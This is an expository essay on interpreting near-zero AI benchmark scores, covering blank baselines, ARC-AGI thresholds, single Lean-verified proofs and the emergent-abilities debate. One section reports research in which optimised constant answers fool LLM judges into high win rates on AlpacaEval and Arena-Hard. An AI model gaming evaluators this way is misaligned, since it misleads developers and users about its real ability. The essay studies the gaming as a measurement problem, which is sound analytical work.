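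Both blanks get the same score each time they run on the same tasks, so for a fixed set the LoB equals the floor. To draw conclusions about other tasks of the same kind, a tester has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. For the blank that scores 9.6% on 115 retail tasks, the standard deviation of the score between sets of that size would be about 2.7 percentage points. The LoB is then 9.6 + 1.645 × 2.7, or about 14%.

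Subtracting a floor like this can give badly misleading results. The rescaling formula assumes that an able agent earns all the marks that the blank gets and then more, but a weak agent that tries to help may grant refunds it should have refused. Suppose it solves 20% of the airline tasks that the blank fails and mishandles half of those that the blank passes. Its score is 0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 50%, or about 31%, which is 7 points below the score for doing nothing, although the agent can do things that the blank can't. It would be better to report the two groups of tasks separately. On the 62% of tasks that the blank fails, the floor is zero by construction, so doing nothing can't explain any success there.

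### Answers shuffled between tasks

Some scores have no obvious chance rate. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether an AI agent takes the same steps when it gets the same task in another language. They collected 2.38 million runs from eight models on six benchmarks in 41 languages. In each run, the model wrote a series of calls to five tools: search, calculate, translate, summarise and finish. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them.

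They compared two such sequences, or *traces*, by the share of calls that match in order:

similarity = 2M/(length of A + length of B)

Here M is the number of calls in the matching stretches. For instance, "translate, search, finish" and "translate, summarise, finish" have two matching calls out of three, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. An agent could easily produce those two traces for unrelated tasks.

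A model doesn't always repeat its own steps even in one language, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran every task twice. They divided the average similarity between languages by the average similarity between two runs in the same language. The ratio was 71–73% for four of the larger models when they always chose the most likely next word, so the models seemed to keep nearly three quarters of their way of working when the language changed.

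To find the floor, the researchers randomly reassigned traces to tasks, within each language and among traces of similar length, and recomputed the similarity. They did this 200 times for each combination of model, benchmark and condition. The shuffling removed only the connection between traces and tasks, and preserved the model, the language and the lengths of the traces. The average similarity was still about 0.56.

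The floor also varied widely, ranging for Qwen3-8B alone from 0.314 on a benchmark with long traces to 0.947 on Belebele, a reading test. This model's traces averaged about two calls across the benchmarks. If a model picked two calls uniformly from five tools, two of its traces would have an average similarity of about 0.31. Real models prefer certain tools and routines, so a floor calculated from the number of tools could have been much too low.

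Mukherjee and colleagues then applied the rescaling formula with the measured floor in place of the chance rate, and the 71–73% fell to 15–18%. To see why the drop is so large, suppose the similarity is 0.90 within a language and 0.65 between languages, and the floor is 0.60. The raw ratio is 0.65/0.90, or 72%. Subtracting the floor from both similarities gives 0.05/0.30, or 17%. The gap between them is still 0.25, but the subtraction removes a larger share of the smaller similarity, so the ratio falls.

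The correction also reversed a ranking. Qwen3-8B had kept more of its behaviour across languages than the smaller Gemma-3-4B, by 0.735 to 0.654, but after the correction Gemma-3-4B led by 0.155 to 0.109. On Belebele, Qwen3-8B's similarity between languages was 0.9497, just 0.0024 above its floor. The corrected value is 0.046, and it would be negative if the floor were 0.005 higher. A floor this close to the maximum leaves almost no room for scores above it, however accurately it is measured.

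Shuffling is a strict choice of blank. An agent that sensibly translated, searched and finished on every task in every language would behave identically across languages, but shuffling its traces would change nothing, so its floor would be 1 and it would get no credit. The 15–18% therefore describes how far models fit their steps to the particular task in the same way across languages. The 71–73% also includes general routines, which matter for predicting an agent's costs or auditing its behaviour.

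The same study contains a low score that no blank would have explained. GPT-OSS-120B had a measured accuracy of 1.7% because in most of its runs it named the tools in ordinary prose instead of the required format, so the program that read the traces found nothing. The model also had the two highest raw similarity scores in the study, because two empty traces count as identical. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy to 44%. As with the dead sensor in a blood analyser, testers find this kind of fault by running something that should succeed.

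### Constant answers and automatic judges

Many benchmarks for open-ended questions use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a system's answer to each of 805 instructions with an answer from a reference model, a version of GPT-4, and picks the better one. The score is the share of comparisons the system wins, adjusted for the length of its answers. If the judge picked at random, every system would score 50%.

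Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this judge in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. They first tried texts that praised themselves or asked for a high rating, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The floor for an ordinary constant answer against a competent opponent is therefore near zero, so subtracting 50 points for chance would make no sense.

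They then optimised a constant answer to win, and the results were very different:

| Benchmark | Optimised constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The optimised answer is a worse blank than the others, even though it contains no more help for the user and reveals more of the judge's weaknesses. A blank should take the test in the normal way, and a system without the ability would not produce this answer by accident. Zheng and colleagues had to search for it. A laboratory could likewise find a chemical that makes its analyser give a very high reading and add it to a blank sample. It would learn something useful about how to fool the analyser, but it wouldn't use that reading as the LoB for ordinary patients.

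Using 86.5% as the floor would also leave AlpacaEval 2.0 unable to detect ability in any genuine model, because none had scored that high. The figure is better read as measuring how easily someone can game the test. It gives good reason to distrust a high score from a developer who could have tuned a system to score well with the judge, but it has little bearing on a low score from a system that nobody tuned that way.

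### Humanity's Last Exam near its floor

It can be hard to say where the floor is, even for a benchmark with short, definite answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that experts wrote for AI systems. When it launched in January 2025, it had 3,000 questions. About 20% were multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest asked for a short answer. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score at most a fifth of 20%, or 4% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.3%, Grok 2 scored 3.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3%.

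If all 600 multiple-choice questions had five options, guessers' total scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points, and the LoB would be about 4.5%. By that standard, these three models had shown none of the ability, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 5.0%, had shown a little.

The 4% is only approximate. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson found in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* that the multiple-choice questions without images have between 2 and 21 options. Some short-answer questions are also easy to guess because the answer is yes or no. *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that random guessing scores about 4.65% on the current set of 2,500 questions, with 3.8 points from multiple choice and nearly 0.8 from 38 yes-or-no questions. The estimate is rough because its inputs came from Claude, an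 AI model, though a simulation in the post gave almost the same result. The 4.65% estimate implies an LoB of about 5.3% for a random guesser.

GPT-4o scores 2.7% on the current set, or about 68 right answers, while the guesser in the blog post would average 116. If that estimate is roughly right, a guesser would do as badly as GPT-4o less than once in a million tests, so bad luck can't explain the difference. The post was a response to a score of 4.8% by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. That model surely didn't know more than GPT-4o, even though it scored higher.

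The way the questions were chosen may explain this. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first gave each proposed question to several leading models. They sent a short-answer question on to human review only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, from more than 70,000 attempts.

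This filter doesn't lower a guesser's score, because a guesser who missed a five-option question still has a one-in-five chance next time. But if a model picks the same wrong option every time, the filter keeps the questions on which it does so, and its score on them will be below chance. Other models that tend to pick the same wrong options will also score lower. Sharma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. All 29 models in their analysis got the same 85 of 513 questions wrong. Even if every question had ten options, 29 independent guessers would all miss only about 24. Some of the 85 may be too hard, with wrong options that every model tends to pick, and some may have a mistake in the answer key.

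The filter doesn't reduce scores to zero either. A model that solves a question on 30% of its attempts has a 70% chance of failing the first check, and still has a 30% chance of solving it in the final test. Phan and colleagues attribute the models' non-zero scores to this kind of inconsistency, and decided against filtering more aggressively to remove it. They call the models' true floor an open question and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

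The benchmark's history supports the warning. Between the launch and the current version, the organisers removed faulty and easily searchable questions, added some replacements and changed the judge model. GPT-4o's score fell from 3.3% to 2.7% and OpenAI o1's from 9.1% to 8.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the first two models had got worse and the third had improved.

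The best models now score far above the floor. The top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. Vellum, a company whose blog reproduces figures from the developer, Anthropic, gives 57.8% for the same model and 60.9% for its successor, Fable 5.1, which scores 65.0% with tools. The two figures for Fable 5 differ by 2.3 points, which hardly matters at this level but is nearly as much as GPT-4o's entire score.

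The floor may become important again for weaker models on HLE-Rolling, a continually revised copy of the benchmark in which harder questions have replaced some easy ones. Scale Labs announced an update of it in September 2026. A floor measured on the original questions may not hold for HLE-Rolling, just as an LoB may not hold for a new lot of reagent.

### Naming the blank

A tester who measures the floor doesn't have to assume uniform guessing but does have to choose a blank, and different blanks give different limits. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the floor is 6.0% for an agent that does nothing and 9.6% for one that outputs everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a random guesser would probably beat a much more capable model. A tester could pick whichever blank gives the most convenient answer, while a calculated chance rate may at least seem to be the same for everyone.

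Laboratories have the same difficulty. In the test for tau protein, for example, the blank was a salt solution instead of blood plasma. Laboratories deal with this by stating what the blank was, and a benchmark report can do the same. "The LoB is 14% for an agent that outputs all the data, allowing for the choice of tasks" is a definite claim that others can check. If a system scores 20%, the reader knows that outputting all the data doesn't explain the result, though other tricks might. The chance rate also depends on a choice of blank, because it is the floor for a system that guesses uniformly at random.

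Running several blanks and using the highest limit, as Haynesworth and colleagues did when two reagent lots gave different results, protects against mistaking a cue or a flawed task for ability. But a higher LoB also makes it easier to miss a real ability, and which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to advertise a new skill should have to beat the highest plausible floor. If the aim is instead to show that a model can't help with a cyberattack, the developer has an incentive to choose a blank with a high floor, because it makes a worrying score look like noise.

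The tester should therefore choose the blank before seeing the system's score, and explain which unearned marks it is meant to detect. It also helps to publish the blank's result on each item. If a model and an idle agent both score 6% but pass different tasks, the model's successes were not ones it could have got by doing nothing.

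## Two opposed readings of a score just above zero: ignore it, or accept a single success

Someone who reads that a model scored 3% usually has no blank to compare it with, because measuring a floor takes work. They can instead use one of two opposite rules of thumb. The first is to ignore every score below a set threshold. The second is to accept a single correct answer as proof of ability, as long as the system was very unlikely to have got it by luck.

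### The 5% threshold on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge.

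The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles, but AI systems did very badly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, listed the best scores as of 14 May 2025:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Equivalent in puzzles, out of 120 | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (High) | 3.0% | 3.6 | 34.5% |
| o3 (Medium) | 3.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% |
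| ARChitects, a 2024 contest entry | 2.5% | 3.0 | 56.0% |
| o4-mini (Medium) | 2.4% | 2.9 | 41.8% |
| Icecuber, a 2020 contest entry | 1.6% | 1.9 | 17.0% |
| o1-pro (Low) | 0.9% | 1.1 | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 0.9% | 1.1 | 21.2% |

They advised against treating scores below 5% as meaningful, because such scores probably come from "noise-level heuristics or incidental pattern fits". They based the threshold on experience and gave no calculation for it.

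The table supports their caution. The test had 120 puzzles, so a score of 5% means solving six. OpenAI's o3 solved between three and four (the fraction is presumably because some puzzles have more than one grid to fill in). Icecuber, which searches by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations, solved about two. o3 had beaten Icecuber by 36 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-2 it led by less than two puzzles.

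Random guessing can't explain even Icecuber's two successes, because a grid of just nine cells in ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways. But a system may find the right grid without using fluid intelligence, and the history of ARC-AGI-1 shows how common this can be. The best entry in its 2020 contest solved 20% of the private test puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry, mostly through variations of brute-force search. Chollet and his co-authors concluded that nearly half of the puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search. They built ARC-AGI-2 to resist it, but Icecuber still scored 1.6%, down from 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

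If we treat Icecuber as a blank, the floor is above the chance rate, and 5% is a rough limit of blank. A score of 3% then gives no good reason to say that a system has fluid intelligence or that it lacks it.

The 5% threshold is also specific to ARC-AGI-2. On τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent that outputs all the data scores 9.6%, so a score of 6% would not be evidence of ability. On a test with no shortcuts, a 5% threshold could be much too strict.

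### One success as proof

The opposite reading applies to tasks that a system without the ability would almost never pass. If p is the probability of a false pass on one try, the probability of at least one false pass in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n, or about n × p when this is small

As long as this probability is at most 5%, the LoB is zero successes, and a single success lies above it.

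ARC-AGI-3 shows how a designer can keep p small. It consists of simple games, each with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The designers mapped the states that a player could reach in a level and estimated how often random moves would win (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). They accepted a level only if random play won at most once in 10,000 attempts.

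With that value of p, a single success counts as a detection if there were no more than about 510 tries. The set used to test commercial models has 55 games. If each has five levels, one run through all of them gives a random player at most 275 tries and a 2.7% chance of winning at least one level. Two runs raise that chance to just over 5%, so a single win would no longer count as a detection.

The designers made an exception for the first level of each game, which is a tutorial. In one of the public games, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. If all 55 tutorials were that easy, a random player would win at least one of them in 14% of runs. Winning a later level is therefore strong evidence that the player wasn't moving at random, but winning a tutorial is only weak evidence of that.

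Mathematics offers a cleaner case because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. A random string of symbols would practically never pass as a proof of a given theorem. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus writes its proofs in Lean. Aarhus University, where one of its co-authors works, reports that it resolved 9 of 353 open problems (2.5%) while working on its own for hours or days. Applying the ARC-AGI-2 threshold to that score would mean dismissing nine new mathematical results as noise.

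In December 2026, DeepMind's system Cogentic proved one prediction of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. The conjecture concerns class groups, finite structures that describe how unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proof shows that the 5-torsion part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields. DeepMind reports that it checked the main theorem in Lean without adding axioms, and it announced the result before releasing the code.

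This result has no percentage attached and doesn't need one, because one success is enough to disprove the claim that AI systems cannot contribute to proving long-standing conjectures, however many other problems the systems have failed to solve.

### What the inference needs

A single success supports this conclusion only if the checker is sound, the system had no access to the answer, no person supplied the decisive step, and the tester counted all the attempts.

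A success can be worthless if the checker accepts wrong answers. On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes some tasks, so one pass proves very little. Proof checkers are far more reliable, and in *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, Kimura (2026) went further and checked the Lean proofs with two independent kernels, the small core programs that verify each step.

However, a proof checker verifies only the statements and proofs it is given. Kimura's result is a complete list of 16,453,493 number fields, and Lean checks two steps of the argument, a bound on certain zeros of a function and the resulting bound on the size of the fields. Kimura relied on an established sieve and published tables to rule out fields in part of the remaining range and list the rest. A formal statement can also differ from the theorem that people have in mind, and the checker would still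 accept a correct proof of it, so somebody has to compare the two.

Leaked answers are a danger mainly when a solution already exists. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves, although it cannot work out a game itself. For this reason, the Foundation never includes scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

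A system can also have learned a test's format without having seen its answers. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version, the model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's usual colours. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. The private puzzles may therefore have been more familiar to it than their designers intended, even if it had never seen them.

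An open problem largely avoids this danger because it has no published solution, except perhaps one unnoticed in an obscure paper. By contrast, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of a theorem that humans had already proved. The agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, whereas mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Their success shows that they could translate and complete a very long argument, but not that they could have discovered it.

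Human help is harder to rule out. Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances, but the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided it. The Cohen–Lenstra proof therefore shows what the system can do with an expert's guidance, but not how it would have done alone. Such a success is much easier to interpret when a paper explains clearly who did what. For example, *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026) states that GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematical content of the first version of the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed that version, recomputed the results and wrote a draft. The human author then checked the draft line by line and rewrote most of it.

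Help on a benchmark often comes from a *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 using three of its public games, and then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The model could therefore win the first game with the right support, but that success may be little evidence of how it would do on another game.

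The number of attempts matters for two reasons. If a checker sometimes errs, more attempts give it more chances to pass something wrong, as in the ARC-AGI-3 calculation. If the checker never errs, a success remains valid however many other attempts failed, but we still need to know how many failed to estimate how often the system succeeds. AlphaProof Nexus is known to have attempted 353 problems. A laboratory that announces one proof may have tried two problems or two thousand, and a reader who doesn't know which can't estimate how the system would do on the next problem. The number of entries matters in a contest too, because the best of many attempts generally looks better than a typical one. The 49% that the 2020 entries solved between them is not the score of any single program.

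### Whether a success occurs and how often

A threshold like the one for ARC-AGI-2 is for judging whether a system succeeds more often than a blank does, whereas a single success, such as the proof, can show under the right conditions that the system succeeds at all. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, can prove new theorems, but it would probably fail on about 39 of every 40 problems drawn from the same collection.

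Which answer matters depends on how the score will be used. A firm that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know how often the agent gets them right, and one correct refund is almost no evidence of that. A tester trying to rule out a model's ability to break into a certain kind of computer system should take one real break-in very seriously, because an attacker can try again after each failure.

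The two readings truly conflict when people disagree about what ability a success demonstrates. In mathematics, people usually want the proof itself, and a proof found by tedious search still proves the theorem. On ARC-AGI-2, a correct grid matters only as a sign of fluid intelligence, and a brute-force program can produce the grid without showing any. So one success can prove that a system can do a task and still be poor evidence of the more general ability the benchmark is named after.

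Even the people who set the 5% threshold do not always apply it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that gave its third prize for papers to CompressARC, a tiny neural network with 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on each puzzle alone. Although CompressARC scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues say it shows that a system can solve abstract reasoning tasks without large-scale pretraining. They also had a stronger result, since CompressARC scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1. In addition, several of the usual explanations for a lucky 4% don't apply, because the network has seen no other puzzles and has no library of hand-written operations.

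A threshold based on the share of tasks solved can't carry over directly to ARC-AGI-3, because that benchmark's score measures efficiency. For each level that a system completes, the grader divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system used, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. A system that takes five times as many on every level scores 4% overall, even if it completes every game.

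Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the top score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. If all 55 games had five levels, each of these records would give a score of about 0.5%:

| Levels won | Actions used, compared with the human baseline |
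|---|---|
| The tutorial in all 55 games | 3.7 times as many |
| The tutorial in 4 games | The same number |
| All five levels of a single game | 1.9 times as many |

Winning four tutorials would be a modest achievement, while working out one entire game would show that the system could discover unknown rules and use them to the end. The average can't distinguish these cases, so someone looking for a first sign of the ability would need the results for each level.

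### What followed the low scores

Systems soon did much better on both benchmarks. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which closed that November, scored 24%. Around the same time, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with a harness that refined its answers over many rounds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that the best scored 91.25%. The May 2025 scores came from a different set of puzzles than the contest scores, but the designers had matched the sets so that average human accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point.

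Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best verified score by July 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% on an adapted setup.

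So a score below 5% was a poor guide to how long either benchmark would last. A developer who concluded from o3's 3% that fluid intelligence was many years away would have been badly wrong about ARC-AGI-2.

This doesn't prove that the 3% was meaningful. The later scores came from different systems, and Icecuber's 1.6% came before the same rise without contributing to it. These benchmarks are also famous, with large prizes and most leading laboratories working on them. Scores may stay low for much longer on a test that nobody is trying to beat.

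Some of the early scores were low partly because of how the models took the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses long conversations. The model then won all six levels. That one success was enough to show that the model could play the game, even though running the official setup again might have produced many more failures.

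## The view that a finer measure can see below the floor

GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low partly because of how the model took the test. A low score can also come from how the tester marks the answers. If an item earns credit only when the whole answer is right, a system can improve for a long time and still score zero. On this view, a tester who gives credit for partly correct answers, or runs many more attempts, may see an ability growing well before the usual score rises.

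### How a score can stay at zero

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the correct answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact match requires all five, so its probability is p⁵:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average tokens right, out of 5 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
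| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

When the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.2 to 0.5, exact matches increase by only 3 percentage points. An equal rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 points. On a graph of exact matches, steady progress looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb.

The limited number of items makes the flat stretch look even flatter. If a test has n items and marks each one right or wrong, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, which is the test's *resolution*. On a 100-item test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.24% will usually score 0%, and otherwise it will score at least 1%, more than four times its true accuracy. The smallest accuracy that the test can detect reliably is higher than 1/n.

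### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models, so a dangerous one might appear without warning.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule could produce these jumps. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more problems, even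 the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches.

They also examined published results on BIG-bench. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable measures, but they appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred ones. Two all-or-nothing measures, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers used each measure, because a widely used measure would account for many cases anyway.

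Finally, they created jumps on purpose. Small image-recognition networks improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when the scoring counted only whole sets classified correctly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it did so in any particular published case. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were products of the measure, and allowed that others might be real.

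### Sampling until the first success

Switching to a smoother measure doesn't explain why the score people care about jumps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They kept pass-or-fail grading but ran far more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt an item until it has passed r times, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Unlike pass@k, PassUntil records how many attempts the model needed. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per item, it can register a pass rate of one in 100,000.

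Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. One task was to name 41 films from emoji descriptions, and the largest model succeeded on 0.26% of attempts. With a single attempt per film, it would have scored zero about nine times in ten. When measured with PassUntil, pass rates rose steadily with model size.

The researchers fitted a curve to the smaller models and used it to predict the largest one's pass rate:

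pass rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α come from the fit. In their best result, they fitted each problem separately and predicted that the model would pass 5.987% of attempts on a programming benchmark, and it passed 5.990%. The same method overestimated the pass rate on the film task by 19%.

An estimate from a single success also tends to be too high. If the true pass rate is 1%, 1/K averages about 4.7%, because a success on the first or second attempt counts as a pass rate of 100% or 50%. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

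The resolution is infinite only if the number of attempts is infinite. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On three of them, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per item.

### Forecasting from answer probabilities

A method that takes less compute is to show the model the correct answer and record the probability it assigns to each token. Every item then yields a number, even if the model would almost never write that answer. Developers use these numbers to compare sets of training data on small models before paying to train a large one.

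Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models' results predicted which collection would produce the better billion-parameter model. Two programming benchmarks were so hard for the small models that scores on them predicted the winner little better than chance. The average probability the small models gave to the correct answer predicted it about 80% of the time. But on two mathematics benchmarks, using this measure instead made almost no difference, and ordinary accuracy tended to be the better guide once the small models' training budget approached that of the large ones.

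In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a different conclusion about mathematics. They used *bits per byte*, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each measure they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of scores between models relative to the fluctuation of one model's score late in training. Bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. On Minerva MATH, small models' scores in bits per byte ranked pairs of collections correctly 90% of the time, up from 51%.

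The two results are compatible because Heineman and colleagues applied the same measure to the small and the large models, so their 90% means that small models' probabilities predict large models' probabilities. Magnusson and colleagues also exceeded 80% in mathematics when they judged the large models by probability. Neither result shows that small models can predict which large model will solve more mathematics problems. Using bits per byte reduced the error in forecasting a larger model's results on 73% of benchmarks, but on one based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the error rose from 3.5% to 18.6%.

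Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared their forecasts with problems solved. They ran 18 models on solutions written by stronger models and calculated 80 statistics, such as how often the next token was among a model's five most likely. They used four difficult benchmarks to choose weights for these statistics, then used the weighted statistics to predict how the models would rank on two others. The correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by how well they predicted ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

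This is strong evidence that such probabilities carry information about ability. But a single statistic chosen on some benchmarks and tested on the others averaged only 0.54. The choice of statistic and the weights were also based on ordinary scores, so the method needs some benchmarks where those scores already separate the models. A measure that works for one purpose may fail at another. rBridge, a method from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), had been the best available for choosing training data, but it scored only 0.33 at ranking these 18 models.

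### Probability without the answer

A model can assign a high probability to the right answer and still get the item wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question on which the right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model picks the right answer if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but picks a wrong one if that option alone has 0.6.

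The probability of wrong options also tends to rise as models get larger. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with training compute on about 90% of items. Its share of the probability given to all the options rose reliably on only about 40%. Using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for the options, did not restore the reliable link with compute.

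Larger models may just be learning what answers to such questions look like. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, was about as good a guide to training data as the probability of the right one. They suggest that this total may reflect exposure to the subject. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that showing a model the options makes it assign them more probability but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

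Reading a solution is also easier than writing one. A model reading an expert's proof always has the correct previous step, but one early mistake can ruin a proof it writes itself. The measure can instead underestimate a model's ability, because the model may solve a problem by a different route and assign little probability to the expert's.

Defenders can reply that a forecast doesn't need to be a demonstration, and that developers can check it later against ordinary scores, as Patel and colleagues did. The objection doesn't apply to PassUntil, which counts only successes the model itself produces.

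### Abrupt changes under smooth measures

Some jumps in score still appear when the measure is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer followed the same pattern.

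The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean progress on the task. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model could therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without getting any better at picking the right answer.

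Du and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to difficulty, because an easier test in a similar format improved from the start. But Magnusson and colleagues found MMLU one of the easiest benchmarks to predict from small models when they scored the text of each answer, so whether scores look flat may depend on the measure.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly conflicts with both camps. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained when the researchers scored answers with a continuous measure of error instead of exact match. The share of successful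 models grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

Partly resetting a small language model 80 times and retraining it also produced two groups of MMLU scores. One group scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. A jump from 0% to 25% on this test therefore shows only that a model has learned to pick an option.

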